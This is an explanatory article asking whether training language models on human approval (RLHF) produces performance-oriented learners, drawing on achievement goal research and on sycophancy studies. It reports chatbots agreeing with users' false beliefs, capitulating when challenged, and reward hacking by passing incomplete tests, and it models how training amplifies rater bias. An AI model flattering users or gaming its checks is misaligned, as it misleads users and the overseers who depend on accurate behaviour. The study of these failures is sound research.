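# Does training on approval produce performance-oriented rather than mastery-oriented AI learners?

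## What are mastery and performance goals, and what is training on approval?

Achievement goal theory, a branch of educational psychology, studies what students aim for when they work at a task. Since the 1980s, psychologists in this field have distinguished students who aim to become competent (a mastery goal) from students who aim to look competent or outperform others (a performance goal). In machine learning, training on approval means rewarding a model for answers that people like. It is part of how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained this way is in some ways like a student who works for the teacher's good opinion. The question is whether training on approval produces a learner that does what pleases the grader instead of what the task requires.

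In *Approaches to Learning*, Marton and Säljö describe an experiment in which thirty students read a newspaper article about university pass rates. The article's author argued that any measures should go only to the groups with low pass rates. Eight of the students thought the author wanted general measures, which the author in fact opposed. If a student writes up that misreading in clear, confident prose, a marker in a hurry may well reward the wrong answer.

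Suppose a user tells a language model that antibiotics will clear up a cold and asks how to fit the doses around a working day. The model replies warmly with a tidy timetable. The reply is wrong, because antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, but the user will probably rate it well because it provides the timetable they wanted. Researchers call the model's behavior sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false.

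### Goals in the classroom

Carol Dweck, one of the psychologists who introduced the distinction, came to it by studying how children respond to failure. *A Social-Cognitive Approach to Motivation and Personality* (Dweck and Leggett, 1988) describes experiments in which schoolchildren solved eight problems and then met four that were too hard for their age. Some children began to blame their intelligence and resorted to strategies that could never work. Others kept testing ideas, and a few taught themselves better strategies. Both groups had done equally well on the first eight problems, so ability could not explain the difference.

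Dweck attributed the difference to the children's goals. A child with a performance goal wants to be judged competent, while a child with a learning goal, which later writers called a mastery goal, wants to become more competent. Dweck and Leggett described this as the difference between proving one's ability and improving it. In a 1986 article, Dweck also wrote that research had called into question the commonsense belief that large amounts of praise and success will build good motivation.

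John Nicholls started instead from the meaning of "ability". Nicholls (1984) argued in *Achievement motivation* that people can judge their ability against their own past performance, in which case any gain in mastery is a sign of competence. They can also judge it against other people, in which case a gain alone doesn't show competence, since everyone else may have gained as much. Under this second standard, visible hard work becomes evidence against a student's ability, because to show high capacity, Nicholls wrote, a person must achieve more than others with equal effort or match them with less.

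Carole Ames had a third pair of terms, and Ames and Archer (1988), in *Achievement Goals in the Classroom*, merged all three pairs into "mastery" and "performance". They also moved the idea from the laboratory to the classroom by asking 176 students at a school for academically advanced pupils what their classes emphasised. In their scheme, success in a mastery-oriented class means improvement, and mistakes are part of learning. In a performance-oriented class, success means high grades and doing better than others, and mistakes cause anxiety.

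In that survey, students' scores for mastery emphasis and performance emphasis were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so the two are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. A class can emphasise both, and a student can pursue both. Evidence that some kind of training makes a learner more performance-oriented would not by itself show that the learner has become less mastery-oriented. Researchers would have to measure mastery orientation separately.

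Psychologists later divided each goal by whether a person seeks a good outcome or tries to avoid a bad one, a history traced in *Achievement Goal Theory at the Crossroads* (Senko, Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2011). A student with a performance-approach goal wants to appear talented or outperform others, while a student with a performance-avoidance goal wants to avoid looking untalented or doing worse than others. Mastery goals divide the same way, into wanting to learn and wanting to avoid losing a skill or failing to learn. *On the influence of social norms on individual achievement goals* (Bossert, Daumiller and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers now agree on the split for performance goals but not on which other additions the theory needs.

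A second, longer-lasting disagreement is over whether the point of a performance goal is to look able or to beat other people. Dweck treated comparison with others as interesting but inessential. Nicholls made it part of the definition, on the ground that onlookers often judge ability by comparison. Later theorists, including Andrew Elliot, argued that the goal is solely to outperform others, and that wanting to be seen doing so is a separate, self-presentational motive. Some evidence supports this distinction. Senko and colleagues cite interviews with students who had agreed on a questionnaire that they wanted to outperform others. About half gave reasons related to making a good impression, while others mentioned pride or enjoying competition.

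Senko and colleagues therefore divide performance goals into two kinds. An appearance goal is to look able to an audience, and a normative goal is to do better than other people. The distinction is useful because the two goals relate differently to school grades, but many researchers still don't make it. *Performance-approach goal effects depend on how they are defined* (2017), a meta-analysis, reports that some studies measured the wish to show competence and others the wish to beat peers, all under the same name. Definitions have continued to vary since then. Janke (2024), in *Dynamic or Static Goal Regulation*, defines performance goals by comparison with others, while *A study on the impact of need satisfaction on perceived academic performance*, published in March 2026, defines a performance orientation as showing competence to teachers, peers and family. Bossert and colleagues include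 both elements in their definition, but their sample item covers only showing competence.

The differences are easier to see in questionnaire items than in definitions. The appearance and mastery items below come from Bossert and colleagues, who surveyed German pupils about mathematics. The normative item comes from a questionnaire given to German veterinary students for *Study-Related Predictors for Depression, Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Risk*.

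| Goal | What the student wants | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | To develop competence | "In math, I want to learn something interesting" | Bossert and colleagues |
| Appearance (approach) | To look able | "In math, I want to show that I am good at something" | Bossert and colleagues |
| Appearance (avoidance) | Not to look unable | "In math, I don't want that others think I am not smart" | Bossert and colleagues |
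| Normative | To do better than others | "I try to do better in my classes than other students" | *Study-Related Predictors for Depression, Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Risk* |

The appearance goal is the closest classroom match to training on approval, because in both cases success depends on an audience's good opinion. The match is imperfect because people who judge a chatbot's answer may be rewarding it for being pleasant as well as for being able, and psychologists study the wish to be liked separately from appearance goals. *Profiles of Social Achievement Goals Among Korean High School Students*, from January 2026, covers students who strive to be seen as socially desirable, which is a goal about relationships more than schoolwork.

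### Deep and surface strategies

A goal is what a student wants, and a strategy is how the student tries to get it. Marton and Säljö asked their thirty readers to describe how they had read the article. Some had tried to memorise it. Others had looked for the author's point, asked whether the conclusions followed, and related the argument to what they already knew. This second group used a deep strategy, which means studying by explaining material and connecting it to other ideas. A surface strategy is a way of earning a good mark without the understanding the mark is meant to show, and rote memorising is the standard example.

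Thirteen of the fourteen students whose accounts showed a surface approach missed the article's argument. All nine who clearly took a deep approach understood it, at least in outline. The other seven accounts were unclear. Marton and Säljö concede that they had looked for differences in process that matched the differences in understanding, which makes the close fit less surprising. But they point to later studies that assessed the two independently and found the same relation.

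They also tried to produce deep learning. Thirty students read a textbook chapter, and half of them, chosen at random, had to answer questions between sections about what the sub-sections were, how they related, and what the section was about in a sentence or two. Deep readers had been asking themselves these questions unprompted. The students who had to answer them remembered less, averaging 34.5 on a test straight afterwards against 45.7 for the students who simply read, and 21.0 against 30.2 some two months later.

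Once the students knew what the questions would be, they learned to skim each section for something to mention. In a further experiment with forty students, one group faced questions about a text's reasoning, and about half of that group did much the same. They could summarise the text but could not show that they understood it. Being able to summarise a text is normally a sign of understanding it, but when an examiner demands a summary, some students produce one without understanding the text.

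Performance goals do not by definition imply surface strategies. Noel Entwistle, who brought the Swedish work to British universities, and his colleagues noted a third, "strategic" approach. *Deep and Surface Approaches to Learning* summarises it as aiming for top achievement and using deep or surface methods as the occasion requires. A student who cares only about marks will study deeply if nothing else earns them, so the student's approach depends a great deal on what the grader can detect. Good marks do not always require deep study. Marton and Säljö report that in certain subjects, students who combined a piecemeal approach with hard work did just as well as students who read for the whole argument.

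### How approval training works

The standard form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

The process begins with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of web text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Such a model continues the text it is given, but doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given "The president of the united states in 2006 was" adds George W. Bush's name, then continues with executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore first train the model on example questions with good answers, roughly 10,000 in the classic recipe, until it replies as an assistant would.

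Next, the model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater (the person whose judgement supplies the training signal) picks the better one. OpenAI did this for about 33,000 prompts. The outputs often come from the same model, and the choice depends on how each one looks to the rater, though the format resembles a contest and so perhaps a normative goal. The record shows which output the rater picked, but not whether they picked it for its accuracy or its pleasant layout.

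People cannot read every output generated during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score outputs in their place. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the assistant model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers train it until it tends to give higher numbers to the outputs that raters chose than to the ones they rejected.

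Developers then use the reward model to train the model they want to improve. Researchers call this model the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy responds to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats many times.

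Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing a proxy too hard can produce a policy nobody wanted. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures that distance, multiplied by a coefficient, β. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small β lets it change more to raise the score. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish movement toward better answers from movement toward answers that are merely better liked.

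Some developers leave out one or more of these parts. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

### Correctness, rating and score

Correctness is whether the answer is right. The human rating is a reader's judgment of the answer. The score is the number that training raises, and in the classic recipe it comes from the reward model. People often say a model is "getting better" without specifying which of the three has risen.

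In the antibiotics case, the timetable is incorrect, but the user may still rate it highly. The reward model's score is harder to predict, because the model was not trained on this user's ratings and can only extrapolate from other raters' choices in similar cases. A rater can approve of a wrong answer, and a reward model can give a high score to an answer that raters would not approve of. More careful raters would help with the first problem but do little for the second, which arises because the reward model imitates raters imperfectly.

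It can be difficult to tell from outside whether training has raised raters' approval or only the reward model's score. Lambert mentions length bias among the known problems of RLHF. If training makes answers longer and the score goes up, raters may really like longer answers, or the reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference of theirs. The score alone doesn't show which is true, and neither possibility shows whether the longer answers are more often right. In principle, schoolwork also has a quality, a teacher's opinion of it and a mark, but when a teacher marks an essay personally, the opinion and the mark are nearly the same thing. In approval training at scale, a separate reward model produces the score from what it has learned of raters' opinions.

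### Annotators, users and mechanical checks

Approval can come from paid annotators or from users. An annotator judges answers to somebody else's question, usually under written instructions, and the developer can hire for expertise and pay for the time it takes to look things up. A medically trained annotator with ten minutes would probably reject the antibiotics timetable, while the user who asked for it had no reason to. But users know what they wanted, and they sometimes find out whether the advice worked or the code ran. Their approval reaches developers through ratings inside a product, or through sites such as Arena, where visitors compare answers from anonymous models side by side.

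A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check rather than anyone's opinion. The check might be a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one) or a proof checker. Lambert and the other developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, named training on such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024. The score follows correctness only as far as the check captures it, so a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without doing the job. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the trained score without doing the intended task better, and it can happen without a rater.

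Developers now combine these signals, so current models are not the product of approval alone. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose recipe other developers have copied, relied more heavily on verifiable rewards. Its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then retrained the model on about 800,000 filtered samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. They added reward models of human preference only in the final stage, alongside verifiable rewards.

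The newest recipes in Lambert's account divide training further. Developers train separate specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to imitate them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. Lambert also describes a shift from human data toward data that other models generate or judge. The example answers for Tülu 3 came mostly from models such as GPT-4o that had already been through preference training, so Tülu 3 presumably picked up some of the raters' preferences from those answers before any rater had seen its own work.

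It is hard to say how much approval influences the strongest commercial models. Lambert notes that the companies behind the most complex models have not released full details of their training, beyond the fact that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of it. He says preference training is mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers now do much of the training in mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, since a machine can check the result. Explanations, summaries and everyday advice, including advice about a cold, often can't be checked this way, so developers still rely on ratings from people or from models that imitate them.

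## Do students who work for approval learn less?

Classroom research may show how approval affects learners, because teachers judge much of their students' work by opinion, as raters do with a chatbot's answers. Its results are weaker than the founders of achievement goal theory expected. Students who want to look able get slightly lower grades on average, but experiments have not clearly shown that this desire is the cause. Students who want to beat their classmates get slightly higher grades, and students who want to learn often get much the same grades as everyone else.

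### How students study

Ames and Archer, whose survey found that mastery and performance emphasis were separate dimensions, also asked the students fifteen questions about study strategies, such as planning study time and relating new material to what they already knew. Students who thought their class put more emphasis on mastery reported using more of these strategies. The correlation was 0.49 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even after Ames and Archer allowed for how able the students thought they were. Students who saw more emphasis on mastery also liked the class more and preferred projects that would teach them a lot, even if they would make many mistakes. An emphasis on performance had no significant relation to strategies or to the choice of project.

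Ames and Archer then split the students into four groups, according to whether they rated their class above or below the median on mastery emphasis and on performance emphasis. The strategy scale ran from 15 to 75. Among students who saw a strong emphasis on mastery, the average was 47.7 for those who saw little emphasis on performance and 50.6 for those who saw a lot. Among students who saw little emphasis on mastery, the averages were 39.6 for those who saw little emphasis on performance and 41.6 for those who saw a lot. Neither difference was significant, so poorer study habits were associated with low mastery emphasis rather than high performance emphasis. Ames and Archer concluded that telling teachers to play down comparisons between students might not be enough to make a class mastery-oriented.

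All of this comes from one questionnaire, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Students who study well may notice more of their teacher's interest in improvement. The questionnaire also measured what students thought their class emphasised, which isn't the same as what they wanted themselves, though the two tend to go together. Butera, Dompnier and Darnon (2024), in *Achievement Goals*, describe a meta-analysis of 68 samples in which each kind of classroom emphasis correlated most strongly with the matching personal goal. More seriously, Ames and Archer did not measure how much students learned.

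### Goals and grades

In their 2011 review, Senko and colleagues reported that students with mastery goals were more interested in their classes, kept going when the work was hard, asked for help when confused and used deep study strategies. But their grades were usually no better than those of students without such goals. The founders of the theory had expected mastery goals to match or beat performance goals on every outcome, including grades.

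Some researchers have found an indirect link between mastery goals and achievement. In *Investigating the effects of students' achievement goal orientation and learning strategies*, Fabiyi, Olaogun and colleagues surveyed 294 engineering students and found that mastery goals went with deep strategies, which predicted higher achievement. Senko and colleagues cite a few earlier studies with the same pattern, but also several in which deep strategies did not predict achievement. Much may depend on whether a course's exams test deep understanding, though the evidence on that is mixed too. In one study, Swiss university students had to apply, analyse and synthesise what they had learned in their exams, and wanting to outperform others still predicted high marks.

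Performance goals predicted grades in opposite directions, depending on how researchers measured them. A 2010 meta-analysis by Chris Hulleman and colleagues sorted 98 studies of performance goals by the wording of their questionnaires. Senko and colleagues report that the average correlation with achievement was +0.14 when most of the items were about outperforming others (normative goals) and −0.14 when most were about demonstrating ability (appearance goals).

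A correlation of 0.14 is small, with the goal accounting for about 2% of the variation in achievement. The difference in sign still matters because approval training most resembles the appearance goal. The difference also helps explain why earlier studies that did not separate the two goals disagreed about whether performance goals help or hurt.

Senko and colleagues found that normative goals still predicted achievement in 17 of the 18 studies that controlled for students' earlier ability or their confidence. They were checking critics' suspicion that normative goals predict good grades only because able students are more likely to adopt them. In the 24 studies they used, which had measured earlier ability or confidence, earlier ability had nearly the same weak correlation with normative goals (0.10) as with mastery goals (0.08).

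That check does not cover appearance goals. Students who are already doing badly may start to care more about looking able, so low grades could cause the goal rather than result from it. Senko and colleagues also note that appearance goals have been associated with test anxiety, low effort and low interest, any of which could lower grades. Most of this evidence is correlational.

Senko and colleagues collected 24 studies that measured students' goals and surface strategies, most of which also measured achievement. Normative goals, which are goals to outperform others, had an average correlation of 0.20 with surface strategies such as rote memorising, and so did mastery goals. Surface strategies had essentially no correlation with achievement (−0.01). Rote memorising is therefore unlikely to explain competitive students' grades, and it apparently did little to raise scores on teachers' tests.

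### Following the teacher's cues

In 2008 Senko and Miles proposed a different explanation, the learning agenda account. Students who want to outperform their classmates have to score well on criteria that the teacher sets. It therefore helps them to find out what the teacher considers important, from hints, study guides and stated demands, and to study that material whether or not it interests them. Students with a mastery goal have more freedom, because for them success means feeling that they have learned or improved. They can spend the week on the most interesting chapter, learn it thoroughly and neglect a duller chapter that is also on the exam.

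Senko and Miles found that students with mastery goals reported giving priority to material that interested them, sometimes to the point of neglecting the rest, and that this habit predicted lower grades. Students with normative goals, who aim to outperform others, tended not to study this way.

Senko, Belmonte and Yakhkind (2012), in *How students' achievement goals shape their beliefs about effective teaching*, tested the account by asking 157 university students to build an ideal professor. The students had an imaginary budget to spend on nine qualities, such as enthusiasm, expertise and a reasonable workload, with a limit of $10 on each. The budget was $20 at first, then $40 and finally $60. Students who rate such qualities one at a time can say they want all of them, but with only $20 they had to show which ones they considered necessary.

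Students with stronger performance goals spent more of the $20 on a professor who was clear about how to succeed, including which material mattered most for exams, and on a clear presentation style that made note-taking easy. Students with stronger mastery goals spent more on intellectual challenge and expertise. Students with stronger performance goals treated helpful feedback beyond a grade as a luxury, giving it a larger share of their money only once they had bought the essentials.

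These differences fit the learning agenda account, but they were modest. Students' goals explained 9% of the variation in spending on intellectual challenge and 4% of the variation in spending on clarity about how to succeed. The professors were also imaginary, and a student who values cues may not make good use of them. An earlier experiment described by Senko, Belmonte and Yakhkind comes closer to measuring actual behaviour. Participants exchanged ideas about a problem with someone who was secretly working for the researchers, then submitted their own solutions. Those with a performance goal used more of the other person's strong ideas and fewer of the weak ones than those with a mastery goal.

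Part of the advantage may also come from difficulty, since beating other people is usually harder than learning something to one's own satisfaction, and a harder goal can prompt more effort. In one experiment that Senko and colleagues review, participants with a deliberately difficult mastery goal did as well as those trying to outperform others, and both groups did better than those with an ordinary mastery goal.

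Neither explanation accounts for the lower grades of students with appearance goals. The professor study measured only the wish to do better than other students. Students who want the teacher to think they are clever have just as much reason to watch for the teacher's cues, so if the learning agenda explanation is right, they should get good grades too. Either something else offsets this benefit, or the correlation arises because weaker students worry more about how they look.

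If the learning agenda account is right, grades are also a doubtful measure of learning, because they partly reflect how closely a student's studying matched the teacher's priorities. Senko and colleagues suggest that some students with mastery goals may have learned a good deal that their grades do not show, but they say this still needs direct testing.

### Working to please the teacher

Wanting to look able is not quite the same as wanting to please. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivational Orientations in the Classroom*, Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) directly measured how much 797 Californian children in third to eighth grade wanted to please their teacher. An older questionnaire had made children choose between curiosity and reasons such as pleasing the teacher to explain why they worked. Lepper and colleagues split each choice into two questions, so that a child could agree with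 both or neither.

On the new questionnaire, children's wish to please the teacher was unrelated to their intrinsic motivation, or how much they worked out of curiosity, enjoyment or a liking for challenge (the correlation was −0.06). The correlation was slightly negative among white children (−0.14) and slightly positive among Chinese American children (0.15). A learner who works for approval may therefore still be interested in the subject.

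The evidence on achievement is less encouraging but harder to interpret. Lepper and colleagues measured extrinsic motivation on a scale that combined the wish to please the teacher with a preference for easy work and dependence on the teacher for help. Scores on that scale correlated at −0.23 with grades and −0.32 with standardised test scores. We can't tell from these figures how much of the deficit, if any, comes from working to please, because children who prefer easy work might well do badly for reasons unrelated to approval. Taken separately, each of the three motives correlated negatively with test scores in both mathematics and reading, but only three of the six correlations were significant.

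Even the wish for good grades was hard to classify. Lepper and colleagues had to drop two questions about it because children who said they worked for good grades also tended to score higher on intrinsic motivation.

Self-reports are a further problem because students can win approval by saying they love learning. Some of the children also took a test that measured their tendency to give answers that would make them look good, such as claiming never to shout when angry. Children with a stronger tendency to do this also rated themselves as more intrinsically motivated (0.42). Older students seem to know that a love of learning wins approval. Senko and colleagues cite research in which university students were asked whether mastery or performance goals would please their teacher more, and they chose mastery goals. Butera and colleagues add that students report stronger mastery goals when they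 need a teacher's appreciation.

Mastery goals seldom predict grades, perhaps partly because some students who report them are expressing the values they think their school wants to hear. In a study that Senko and colleagues cite, mastery goals predicted achievement more strongly among students who were not reporting them to make a good impression.

### What happens when researchers assign the goal

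Experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers can assign goals at random and then measure how well people do. *A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) pooled 90 such studies with 11,247 participants. People given a mastery goal did better at the task than people given a performance goal, by 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28). With a gap that size, the average person in the mastery group would outscore about 61% of the performance group. Results varied widely from study to study.

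On average, people given mastery goals performed better than people given no goal (d = 0.21), while performance goals made no significant difference (d = −0.08). The gap between the two therefore seems to come mainly from the benefit of mastery goals. Similarly, in Ames and Archer's survey, the presence or absence of a mastery emphasis mattered, while the performance emphasis made little difference.

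Noordzij and colleagues then divided the studies by how and where the researchers induced the goals. Each figure below is the advantage of a mastery goal over a performance goal. Where the 95% interval includes zero, the studies did not detect an advantage.

| Studies | Number of results | Mastery advantage (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance goal was to make an impression | 21 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
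| Performance goal was to outdo others | 37 | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.46 |
| Laboratory | 47 | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Education | 11 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.43 |
| Researchers assigned a goal | 19 | 0.62 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Researchers changed the climate | 37 | 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.41 |

The studies closest to approval gave participants the goal of making an impression. A typical instruction told them that the task was an opportunity to demonstrate their logical reasoning. Mastery goals had an advantage of only 0.14 over this goal, which was not significant. Their advantage over the goal of outdoing others was larger, although the difference between the two advantages was also not significant. If working for an audience's good opinion were especially harmful, mastery goals should have had their largest advantage over the goal of making an impression. This pattern is the reverse of what the correlations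 with grades would suggest, and it weakens the case that approval training should harm learning.

One possible reason is that the experiments gave participants little opportunity to look clever without doing the task well, because the best way to look clever on a puzzle with a right answer is to solve it. The audience was also often a researcher the participant would never meet again, whereas a pupil may spend a year trying to impress the same teacher. Appearance goals could do more harm when the work is harder to check and the audience matters more, but these experiments provide no evidence of that.

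In education, the estimated advantage of mastery goals was 0.20, close to the laboratory figure of 0.26. With only 11 results, the education estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it does not show that mastery goals are useless in schools. Most of the evidence comes from adults doing short tasks in laboratories. For participants aged 12 to 18, the estimated advantage was 0.10, which was also not significant. So far, there is little experimental evidence that mastery goals raise pupils' marks.

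How researchers induced the goal made a larger difference. Some assigned it outright, for example by telling trainees that their goal was to perform well relative to others, while others changed the climate through cues about the activity's purpose or the way a teacher ran the class. Assigned goals gave a significantly larger advantage (0.62) than climates (0.16, not significant). This may be partly because people can easily miss or ignore a climate. The advantage was 0.44 in studies that checked whether the manipulation had worked and 0.10 in studies that did not. A climate may also need more time to take effect than most experiments allow.

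Older experiments give somewhat more support to the idea that appearance goals do harm. A 1997 meta-analysis of 24 experiments found that performance goals generally impaired performance. Senko and colleagues re-examined those experiments and found that only two had used a normative goal, and neither showed any difference from a mastery goal. The harm appeared in experiments on demonstrating competence, or on related ideas such as working for external rewards.

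Senko and colleagues also looked at experiments in which the task required deep learning. People with mastery goals did better than people with appearance goals on six of 22 performance measures, with no difference on the other 16. In the three experiments that also included people with no assigned goal, appearance goals led to worse performance than no assigned goal in three of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other 11. Appearance goals may therefore do some harm when a task calls for understanding, but most comparisons detected none.

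### What to expect of a learner rewarded by approval

The classroom evidence does not support the idea that approval training will make a model learn less overall. The learning agenda account predicts only that a learner who works for approval will pick up whatever the rater notices and values. A model whose raters look up every factual claim should become more accurate. If the raters judge by tone and layout, its answers should become warmer and tidier, but their accuracy could stay the same or fall.

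On this account, training on approval should do damage mainly on conflict items, which are questions where raters prefer an incorrect answer. On other questions, a model trained on approval might do as well as one trained on correctness, just as students who study what the teacher cares about often get good marks.

Working for approval also need not reduce learning. Ames and Archer's students reported good study habits in classes that emphasised both mastery and performance, and in the experiments performance goals did little harm compared with no goal. By analogy, a model trained on a mixture of ratings and verifiable rewards might learn much of what the verifiable rewards teach. It would be most at risk of learning less on tasks where ratings are the only signal. This is an extrapolation, since noticing a teacher's interest in improvement is different from having to write code that passes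 a test.

How far the negative correlation between appearance goals and grades applies to AI learners depends on its cause. Hulleman and colleagues suggested that students with these goals confuse their performance with their self-worth, and other researchers have linked the goals to anxiety and low effort. If the lower grades come from worry or wounded pride, there is little reason to expect the same effect in a language model. If they come from focusing on what others can see and neglecting the rest, approval training could well have a similar effect, because it rewards only what raters or the reward model can detect. The classroom studies do not separate these explanations.

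The experiments on climate are also only a loose guide. Approval training resembles a climate more than an assigned goal, since it rewards some answers over others without necessarily specifying a goal. But the people in those experiments could ignore the cues around them, whereas training changes a model directly. Approval training might therefore do harm even though climates had no significant effect on performance. Even a slight preference among raters for pleasing answers could add up over many rounds of training. A developer who looked only at average test scores might miss the result, because the pleasing answer and the correct one are the same on most test questions.

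## Why would optimising for approval reward appearance over correctness?

When raters prefer an incorrect answer, the damage from approval training depends on how strong that preference is and how much training amplifies it. Raters seem to prefer agreeable answers only mildly, but training can turn this into a strong tendency in the model.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the ratings used to train such models, which is still relevant.

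"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and structure. A statistical model given only these comparisons predicted the crowdworkers' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, crowdworkers were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. An authoritative tone was another, and in some versions of the analysis it was the stronger predictor. But crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

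Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where the user is wrong, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. That comparison favoured the agreeing answer, because the bare correction explained nothing. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than the agreeing answer. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

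Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. They usually preferred the explained correction to the false answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the false answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a wrong answer is very convincing, but not how often raters see such answers.

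In a related test, the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select from 4,096 answers written by the deceptive model. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Selecting a truthful answer whenever one was available would have lowered that to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

The effects of actual training were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

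More recent work suggests that raters' bias toward agreement is weak and varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets validated the user. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena users and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

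Some of that preference is also reasonable, because users are often right. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data might still learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

### How training amplifies a mild preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a developer optimises a policy against a reward with such a bias. They consider an ideal case in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and the optimiser finds the best possible policy. The best policy balances a high reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it has an exact formula:

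$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and π_base is the starting model. To get the trained model's probability for a response, we multiply its starting probability by the weight e^(βr), then divide by Z, the average weight under the starting model, so that the probabilities add up to one. The strength of optimisation, β, is the inverse of the penalty coefficient that Lambert calls β, so a larger β here lets the trained model move further from the starting model.

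The rewards come from raters' choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. This model assumes that the chance of raters preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, A's reward minus B's is ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a user wants a timetable for treating a cold with antibiotics, and the model either agrees and writes it or corrects the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. If the model agrees 40% of the time before approval training, its odds of agreeing are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Training multiplies these odds by e^(0.5β).

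At β = 2 the multiplier is 2.72, which raises the odds to 1.81 and the probability of agreeing to 64%. At β = 4 the multiplier is 7.39, and the model agrees 83% of the time, well above the raters' 62%. The optimiser moves probability toward whichever answer has the higher reward until the penalty outweighs the gain, whether or not the result matches the raters' rate.

The table repeats the calculation with a different starting model and with different raters.

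| Raters prefer | Agrees before training | Agrees at β = 2 | Agrees at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer, 62% of the time | 40% | 64% | 83% |
| Agreeing answer, 62% of the time | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Correction, 62% of the time | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Even a smaller bias has a non-negligible effect. If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 56% of the time, about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma's data, a model that initially agreed 40% of the time would agree 64% of the time at β = 4.

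The same reasoning applies to any behaviour, with any number of possible responses. Let g measure the behaviour, for instance 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model's average of g is the starting model's average of g times the weight e^(βr), divided by the average weight. Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves

$$\text{change in } g = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

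where the covariance is taken over the starting model's responses. Z is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. When optimisation is weak, there is an even simpler test. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

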